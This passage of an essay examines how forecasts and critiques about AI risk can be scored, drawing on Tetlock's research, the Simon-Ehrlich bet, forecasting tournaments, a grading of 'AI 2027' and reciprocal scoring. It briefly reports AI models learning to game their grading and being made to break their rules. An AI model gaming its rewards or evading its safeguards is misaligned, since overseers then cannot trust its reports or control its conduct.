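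The reasons behind a warning can be easier to check than the warning itself. According to Forbes Australia, the worry was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can measure whether newer models do this more often and whether attempts to stop it work. If models gamed their grading less each year as they became more capable, Christiano would have lost one of his reasons for the warning well before 2029.

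### Claims that AI will go well

Optimists seldom give dates either. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AI systems are already trying to do what people intend, and describes them as really nice and somewhat naive, like a very clever 12-year-old. It admits some doubt and asks for counter-evidence. Another year of nice models would only slightly support its view, because Soares expects weak models to seem nice too.

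An optimistic prediction about AI is technically falsifiable, since a single catastrophe would refute it, but the refutation would come too late to be useful. Until then, an optimist who is wrong will look as credible as one who is right. Each year without a catastrophe makes optimists look more credible and pessimists less so, regardless of who has the better argument. A smaller disaster that people survived could reverse this, even if it had little to do with the pessimists' theory.

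Barnett and colleagues' claim that companies can find and fix problems as they go is more testable. A fault that companies knew about but could not remove would count against it. The book's website gives a possible example, which is that people still find ways to make every new model break its rules. Barnett and colleagues reply that this shows little about superintelligence, which may not face inputs chosen to make it fail. That may be right, but it also sets aside awkward evidence from current models, which they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. They could have pointed instead to the UK AI Security Institute's finding that experts needed far more effort to make a newer model break its rules. That is some evidence that repeated fixing helps, although it doesn't show that the fixes will keep up with more capable models.

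### The appeal of beliefs that nobody can test

People on both sides may have reasons to prefer claims that can't be tested. In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability* (2015), the psychologists Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported four experiments on religious and political beliefs. Religious people held their beliefs more strongly after reading that science could never settle whether God exists. Political partisans became more extreme when they thought a question about their side could not be tested.

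The other two experiments looked at what people do when facts threaten their beliefs. Religious participants gave reasons for their faith that were harder to test. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the facts they read went against them, and a matter of fact when the facts favoured them.

These experiments show that people can find a belief more attractive because nobody can test it, but they don't show that anyone holds a particular belief about AI for that reason. Predictions about superintelligence are hard to test because nobody has built a superintelligence. The experiments do suggest checking whether people change what counts as evidence. A pessimist does this by citing the six cases but calling current models uninformative when they behave well, and an optimist does it by citing current models' good behaviour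 but dismissing their failures as rare or artificial.

The essay's commenters mostly argued about financial motives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work. One commenter said that such people were too motivated to be trusted. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would lose its donors if it said the risk was low. One of the essay's writers said he had published his doubts about AI risk long before planning to start a company.

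Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. The gift could make it easier for him to give up a salary, but it would not protect him from losing the respect of people who know him for warning about AI.

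## What happens to reputations when predictions come due?

Unlike forecasts of extinction, many forecasts come due while the forecaster and her audience are still around. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years studying what happens when they do. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts and compared them with events. The forecasts were not very accurate, and experts who had done badly usually gave a reason why their misses didn't count.

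In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) traces the project to the 1980s, when American liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerously stupid and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union would last. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, both groups interpreted these events to fit what they already thought.

### Scoring political experts

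Tetlock's questions typically offered three possible outcomes. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, which is how close they came to giving 100% to things that happened and 0% to things that didn't.

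The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but they barely beat a baseline that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did much better than Berkeley undergraduates but worse than simple formulas that projected recent trends forward. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best human forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the most sophisticated statistical models explained 47% on average.

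The economist Bryan Caplan, who later bet Yudkowsky that the world would survive until 2030, thinks the comparison with chimps was unfair. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he argues that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. None offered an absurd answer, such as growth of a million per cent, that only an expert would rule out. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the formulas beat the experts.

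Experts' accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on their politics or years of experience, which made little difference. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were more accurate, while hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Hedgehogs got some of the boldest forecasts right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also wrongly predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries.

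The hedgehogs' errors partly cancelled out, so the average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. A funder might therefore learn a good deal by averaging the views of many single-minded critics of an AI plan, as long as the critics don't all hold the same theory.

Famous experts did no better than obscure ones and may have done worse. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a review in which Louis Menand writes that the better known the experts were, the less reliable their guesses were. But Overcoming Bias calls the link mild and reports that nothing in the experts' backgrounds had a statistically significant effect. Fame is therefore not much of a reason to distrust a critic, but if audiences had been rewarding accuracy, the famous experts should have been clearly more accurate. Tetlock suggests in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first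 chapter, that they weren't because the media value people who hold their ground in ideological fights, and good forecasters tend to have nearly the opposite temperament.

### Excuses for missed forecasts

Some of Tetlock's experts said they were wrong only about timing and that the event would still happen. Others said it had nearly happened. A third excuse was that their mistake was useful, because overestimating a danger is safer than missing it.

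Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used several of these excuses when nobody found the weapons of mass destruction they had predicted. Some said the weapons would still turn up, or that Iraq had moved them to Syria. Others accepted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but thought that had been prudent.

A critic who wrote that rival states would break a pause on AI training by 2030 could use the same excuses in 2031. She could say that cheating is still coming, that one government came close to it, or that her warning kept the inspectors alert. Any of these might be true. One way to test her sincerity is to ask whether she would accept the same excuse from an opponent. Collins notes that experts often excused their own failed forecasts as near misses, but almost none of them made the same allowance for other people whose forecasts had nearly come true.

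Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse. Some replied that his questions covered too short a period and that they would turn out to be right in the long run. But they expected very different long-run trends, so only a few of them could be right.

Experts also changed their minds less than they should have. Tetlock used the probabilities they had given earlier to calculate how far a surprising result should move them. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If a result should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 70% to 30%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 46% and a typical hedgehog to about 62%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

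In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, whose supporters help them explain their errors away. A critic of AI plans who writes for one camp has the same protection, because her readers have their own reasons to want her wrong forecasts excused.

Tetlock's finding that experts explain away their errors and update too little has much more data behind it than the popular, stronger claim that failure makes believers more fervent. That claim comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood in 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The book reported that when neither arrived, the group kept its beliefs and began recruiting. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concludes from archives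 that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly used periodicals from the time and information about the members' later lives. If Kelly is right, the most famous example of people doubling down does not support the claim.

Tetlock's study is less informative about audiences because, as Collins points out, the experts were filling in a survey and faced no public shaming. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) argues that public comparisons of rival forecasts would pressure the losers to either acknowledge their mistakes or trivialise them. One of the best-known losers of a public forecast did both, decades apart.

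### What losing a bet cost Paul Ehrlich

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to run down the planet's resources. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep them plentiful. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet and let him choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in September 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. All five became cheaper. Ehrlich posted a cheque for the difference, which was $576 according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

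Ehrlich's scientific career didn't suffer. Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis*, which reposts a *New York Times* article from that year, reports that he had just won a $345,000 MacArthur grant and half of the $240,000 Crafoord Prize, together about 800 times what the bet cost. The committees had probably chosen him before September, but more prizes followed. Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of a history of the bet, adds that Ehrlich and his wife Anne won over a million dollars in prize money during the 1990s. Over roughly the same period, Simon's university salary fell after inflation. Simon, who sometimes lectured in devil's horns, complained that the doomsayers kept being wrong while "their credibility and influence waxes even greater".

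According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend, scientists admired Ehrlich for his work on population biology and on how species shape each other's evolution. The bet tested neither, so the prizes don't show that scientists overlooked a bad forecast. Outside science, people associated him with losing the bet for the rest of his life, and nearly every obituary mentioned it when he died in March 2026. The Breakthrough Institute judges that Simon's optimism also won the wider argument, since worries about overpopulation have almost disappeared from public debate.

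Ehrlich at first said the bet meant nothing, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. He also made the excuse about timing, comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that things are going well. Econlib (2008) quotes a passage in which Ehrlich and his wife call bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". Much later he told the friend who wrote the tribute that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to understand how markets push down the prices of metals.

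By then Ehrlich had tried to get a rematch on better terms. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider listed 15 trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide levels, air pollution in Asia and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. The Ehrlichs wrote that his refusal showed the public that he wouldn't back up his rhetoric. Even an offer of a bet can affect reputations, and both men wanted to choose what to bet on.

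The choice of decade also mattered. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* describes a study which found that Ehrlich would have won in 61% of 98 overlapping ten-year periods, mostly in the twentieth century. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately in each calendar decade since 1900 and found that the two men would have split the wins about evenly. If the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have counted in Ehrlich's favour.

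Suppose the metals had a 60% chance of getting cheaper over a decade if Simon's theory was right, and a 30% chance if Ehrlich's was. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely before the bet should have been only 67% confident in Simon's after he won. The long-run evidence is stronger. Our World in Data finds that the metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. That is close to what Simon had predicted "in the long run", before he agreed to a ten-year test.

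The bet also did not test Ehrlich's policy advice. In December 2026, after a leading scientific journal had called Ehrlich a "visionary", Demsas objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) that his vision included pressing the Indian government to sterilise men who already had several children. A doubling of metal prices in the 1980s would not have made that a good policy.

### The AI questions in a forecasting tournament

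Forecasts about AI have begun to come due in large numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

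The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
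| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, so the experts were only a little less wrong. The difference looks larger over all four questions, where the outcomes were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters' if the outcomes are treated as independent. But all four depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

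The experts lost this advantage on climate questions. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

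Individual participants in both groups failed to beat either a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the trend formula still did at least as well.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

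The tournament's most important result for AI strategy is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

Many people had hoped that short-range records would settle the longer-range dispute. A sceptic could say that superforecasters have the best records and mostly think the danger is small, and a worried expert could answer that superforecasters failed to anticipate the Olympiad gold. Both arguments are weaker because the participants who forecast best in the short range didn't tend to agree with each other about the long run.

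For now, a critic who wants people to believe her about 2100 can't rely on having been right about 2025. But a correlation near zero doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right about catastrophe, or that good judgment about the next three years is useless for judging the next 80. A real connection could be hard to see because accuracy differed little between the groups of participants, and 38 questions are too few to separate skill from luck reliably. Most of the questions were also about subjects other than AI.

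In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. After four months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for support for their own views when there is less risk of an embarrassing score. This fits the economists' models, in which advisers behave worse without feedback. A more innocent explanation is that someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything strange for 2025.

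Epoch AI, a research group, found something similar in a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As a group, the respondents predicted that the best model would score 40% on a very hard mathematics test, and it scored 40.7%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

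Epoch AI's report helps explain why accurate forecasts of test scores resolve few disagreements. Two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, one of the critics who called MIRI's theory unfalsifiable, disagree mainly about what the scores mean. A better record of forecasting scores therefore wouldn't show which of them is right about when AI will transform the economy.

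### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI improves from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and that most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

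They estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. In the story, a leading company reached a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, which by a simple calculation is about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores on a well-known programming test were the biggest disappointment, rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

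The overall grade depends on how these figures are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the graders didn't want those to dominate, so they averaged within each category first. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% or a median of 84%. The graders deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method, but a choice that can change the grade this much should ideally be made before the results are known.

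Another grade was ambiguous because one of the original graphs contained an error. The graph projected the length of programming tasks that AI could complete reliably. Actual progress was 66% of the pace on the published graph, but 104% of the pace that the underlying model should have produced. A critic could fairly insist on using the published graph, because that is what readers saw, but the corrected version is a better test of whether to trust the model.

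Like the excuse about timing, measuring pace assumes that events are heading where the story said they would. A prediction that will never come true looks at first like one that is running late. But the AI Futures Project said how late its predictions were running and recalculated its dates, and Tetlock's hedgehogs seldom committed themselves to anything that specific. At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

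The qualitative grades depend more on judgment. The graders admitted that some predictions were easy, including one that was already true when they published. They had predicted that models would no longer misbehave as badly in public as in 2023 and 2024, and conceded that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode might count against them. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later thought the actual lead was at most two months.

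FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reviewed the scenario separately in April. It had helped write the original forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers, and had given the latest date. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found several "scarily close" parallels. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, as Anthropic's Mythos model did in 2026. Officials in the story also push out people sympathetic to AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a judge blocked.

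The hacking prediction was specific and came true. The comparison with the blacklisting is much looser, because the story was about individuals losing influence inside a company, not the government acting against one. FutureSearch's reviewer acknowledged that he couldn't measure how many details were right. In a story this long, readers will always find some matches, and a fair count would have to include the parts that didn't happen. The reviewer did mention one miss, that China had played a much smaller part than in the story.

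Detailed stories can also distort the judgment of the people who write and read them. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them consider many separate paths to each outcome. The probabilities they gave the paths added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes. Someone who has spent months imagining how AI could take over may also find each path too easy to believe, as may a planner who has spent as long imagining how a treaty could succeed.

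### Other scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest of these public records. Each edition since 2018 has ended with about ten predictions for the following year, which its authors then grade. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half.

It is hard to tell how good 57% is, because the authors gave no probabilities. It would be excellent for a list of long shots and poor for a list of near-certainties, and they say only that most of the events were unlikely. Predictions about products and companies scored 75%, with half credit for partly correct ones. Those about geopolitics scored only 38%, which is discouraging for anyone judging a treaty, although just four of them had been graded.

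Many of the missed forecasts expected events too soon. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, though chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They refuse to change such grades afterwards because they believe a forecast must be able to fail on timing.

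*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, mixes forecasts with advice. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, and that the United States should lock down its AI laboratories to protect their secrets. An outside reader who graded eight of his predictions two years later found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Investment in AI had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. He was wrong in predicting that freely downloadable models would fade away, as the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading American models.

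That failure also affects the advice, because locking down the laboratories would give America a lasting advantage only if rivals couldn't soon build something similar. Another reader objected that the downloadable models were still far behind, so the secrets were worth protecting. The grader had judged the essay by what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken from it, and had said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict. The two readers can therefore at least agree on what evidence to wait for.

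### Who graded whom

These records differ in who picked the claims and who marked them.

| Record | Who chose the claims | Who graded them | Were critics graded on the same claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | The organisers | The organisers | Yes, worried and sceptical participants alike |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Its authors | No |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Its authors | No |
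| *Situational Awareness* | An outside reader, from the essay | The same reader | No |

People who grade themselves have a reason to be generous, though both groups of authors explained their grades, so readers can dispute them. Their control over the questions may matter more. A forecaster who writes her own questions can stick to subjects she understands, whereas participants in the tournament also faced questions on climate and nuclear weapons. Graders also favour claims that are easy to check. The person who graded *Situational Awareness* acknowledged that this pushes any scorecard towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may be more important.

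None of the four records grades policy advice directly. Aschenbrenner could be right that AI will do a researcher's job by 2027 and wrong that locking down the laboratories would help. The verdict on downloadable models comes closest, because it tests an assumption behind his advice. Anyone grading a plan could likewise list the forecasts it depends on and check them.

Critics largely escaped being graded. Someone who dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction in April 2025 made no claim that anyone could grade in February 2026, and could treat the 65% as a victory. FutureSearch is an exception because it gave a different date. It expected AI to outperform the best programmers in about 2032, while *AI 2027* put this in March 2027. During 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved towards FutureSearch's view, so FutureSearch seemed to be winning the argument. Then in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland brought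 their dates forward by about a year and a half, after the length of programming tasks that AI could complete began doubling every four months. FutureSearch moved its own date from 2032 to 2031.

### Forecasters who said they were wrong

The forecasts moved again in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the odds of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The same month, under the headline "I was seriously wrong", Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

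These revisions complicate the February grade. A reader who dismissed *AI 2027* because progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace would have been hasty. But the new dates are also forecasts that nobody can score yet. Frequent revision could also let a forecaster avoid ever being shown wrong, because someone who has said 2027, then 2029, then 2028 and then 2027 again can quote whichever date turns out best. To prevent this, a scorer would have to keep every dated version and average the scores over the whole period, so that a late correction earns only partial credit.

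So far there is little sign that anyone has lost standing over a graded AI forecast. The clearest effect of forecasting records is that they can create reputations. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that later tournaments had shown it was possible to identify forecasting talent, which his first study had not. People became superforecasters because of their scores and did not need to be famous or belong to a movement. Funders and researchers then asked for their views on AI catastrophe, where their scores were much less informative.

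Admitting an error may also hurt a forecaster's reputation less than experts fear, particularly when the correction makes the forecaster's message more urgent. A group that warns about AI loses little standing with its usual readers by announcing that the danger is closer than it thought. Announcing that the danger is further away is harder, because people may stop listening. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in 2025, when they pushed back their dates within months of publishing a scenario with 2027 in its title. Their willingness to make that correction is a better reason to take their later revision seriously than the revision itself.

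## Can critiques be scored before the outcome is known?

The AI forecasts graded in 2025 and 2026 all had outcomes to check them against. Many strategy critiques never will, but a critic can often restate part of a critique as a claim that can be checked early. For the part that can never be checked, researchers have devised scores that compare forecasters' predictions with each other instead of with events.

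### Rewriting the pause critique

The critic who wrote "rival states will not honour a pause" didn't say what would count as a breach. Reversing a claim can expose this kind of vagueness. When Gary Marcus counted all seven of his predictions for 2024 as correct, a reader reversed each one and asked which version described the year better. If a pause held except for one secret training run, "rival states will honour a pause" would describe the outcome about as well as the original, so the critic needs to be more specific.

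Her claim will apply only if the United States and China sign a pause agreement by the end of 2028 that bans training runs above a stated size. A secret training run could stay hidden for years, so she needs an earlier sign of cheating. If she thinks a cheating government would keep inspectors out, she can predict that, within two years of the signing, one of the two governments will refuse an inspection that the agreement requires. She gives this a probability of 70%. Each government will have an excuse for any refusal, so she and the planner name a judge they both trust, such as a particular retired weapons inspector. The planner then gives his own probability, 20%.

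If either government refuses an inspection, the critic's Brier score is 0.09 and the planner's is 0.64. If neither refuses, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.04. An official who first thought the two views equally likely should give the critic's view a 78% chance after a refusal and a 27% chance after two years without one. If the governments never sign, neither forecast can be scored, so the critic could add one that doesn't depend on signing, such as whether either government will publicly reject on-site inspections by the end of 2027.

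Much of the original critique remains unscored. A government could admit every inspector and cheat at a hidden site, or refuse an inspection out of pride while keeping to the limits, so the judge can't tell whether its leaders ever meant to comply. A refusal also wouldn't show that the plan was bad, since a pause with some violations might still be better than no pause. The record should also include the version of the plan that the critic was attacking, in case the planner changes it.

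The condition causes a less obvious problem, because governments choose when to sign, and they probably sign more readily when relations are good. Suppose good and bad relations are equally likely. When relations are good, the governments sign 45% of the time, and 20% of those agreements lead to a refusal. When relations are bad, they sign 5% of the time, and 80% of those agreements lead to a refusal. Then 26% of the agreements they sign will lead to a refusal. But if the planner could persuade them to sign regardless of relations, the figure would be 50%.

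Karger, Monrad and colleagues make the same point about face masks in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). A forecaster who is sure that a mask mandate would save lives might still expect more deaths in a year with a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying. They recommend asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same. Officials deciding whether to push for a pause need an answer to that kind of question, even though nobody could check the answer against events unless the governments signed at once.

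### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcome isn't yet known. The organisers recruit people with strong track records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose two teams are asked how likely a banned training run would be within five years if both governments signed tomorrow. Five people on the other team say 30%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 80%, so their median is 50%. Measured against that median, a forecaster who says 55% has a squared error of 0.0025, and one who says 90% has an error of 0.16. Neither can see the other team's answers, so both have to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy,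 the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on.

But forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on an answer that took little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable, because once all three expect to agree on it, none of them gains by giving a different one. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and that such work leads everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable. The organisers therefore want people with a reputation for accuracy.

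In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in New York. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and a second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, which is reciprocal scoring. The researchers awarded a third group's prizes by lottery. Compared with the lottery group, the typical error was 0.19 standard deviations smaller in the accuracy group and 0.18 smaller in the reciprocal scoring group. On a measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the lottery group.

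This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so participants were predicting the answers of people who had good reason to forecast events accurately. If the question is about a pause agreement that nobody signs, neither group can expect to be scored against what happens. Their only reasons to answer accurately are professional pride and their expectations of each other.

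A second study came closer to this situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that year. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low ranking of contact tracing, but gave less support to the stay-at-home order, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

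The forecasters also estimated total deaths, and their estimates were much too low. They expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, but the United States reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 figure was within the range they had considered plausible, but their estimates were inaccurate even though they agreed with each other.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

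AI is a risky subject for a method that relies on good forecasters to be right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests. If a participant had thought such an outcome was 60% likely but expected the others to say about 10%, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for saying 10% too. Scored against the actual outcome, 60% would have earned a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.81 for 10%.

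Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from summer 2026 of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Choosing the panel by track record only partly solves this problem, because accuracy on short-range questions has not correlated with any particular view of long-run risk.

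Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues respond that few facts stay private when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if a former inspector knows something that each of them has only a 1% chance of finding, the chance that they all miss it is about 61%. Her highest-scoring answer would then usually leave out the fact that would help the officials most. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

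*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a different method, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted get high scores, so a minority answer can still score well. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.

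Suppose officials ask 100 specialists whether a rival would break a pause within five years.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would break the pause | 30% | 15% | +0.69 |
| It would honour the pause | 70% | 85% | −0.19 |

The minority scores higher because its view was more common than respondents predicted. Scoring this way rewards honesty because people usually treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A specialist who expects cheating will tend to think that others underestimate how many people share her view, so she can expect a better score by giving her real opinion, even if she knows that most people disagree. Prelec proves this under assumptions including that respondents start from shared background beliefs, reason consistently and expect others to be honest.

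Prelec's method protects against conformity better than reciprocal scoring does, but it doesn't protect against shared error, since all 100 specialists could honestly report the same mistaken view. A group could also manipulate the scores. If opponents of the pause secretly persuaded enough specialists to predict cheating that half of them did, the score for that answer would rise to 1.20. Officials can use the method to learn what specialists really think when loyalty might otherwise keep them quiet. Reciprocal scoring is better for getting a careful estimate from people who have no strong reason to hide their views.

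Similar scores could apply to other parts of a critique. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests rewarding people for predicting how insightful others will find an explanation, or how much others will think a proposed measure would reduce a risk. A critic could also earn credit for predicting what supporters of the pause will say. Correct predictions would show that she understood their case, though not that she had refuted it.

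### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even when forecasts are scored against real events, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass a calibration test, as Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration*. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who may choose the worst possible weather for the forecaster. She loses if she follows a fixed rule, because Nature can work out her forecast and send a dry day whenever she gives rain a 50% chance or more, and rain whenever she gives it less.

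She can win by choosing partly at random. Suppose she has said 40% on 100 days and 50% on another 100, and it rained on 45 days in each group. That is five too many for 40% and five too few for 50%. Today she tosses a coin to decide which of the two to say. If it rains, saying 50% improves her record at 50%, while saying 40% damages her record at 40% by a similar amount. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The weather is chosen without knowledge of the toss, so neither outcome hurts her much on average. Over thousands of days, her stated probabilities come close to the actual frequencies of rain, and she can bring them closer still by choosing between probabilities less than ten points apart.

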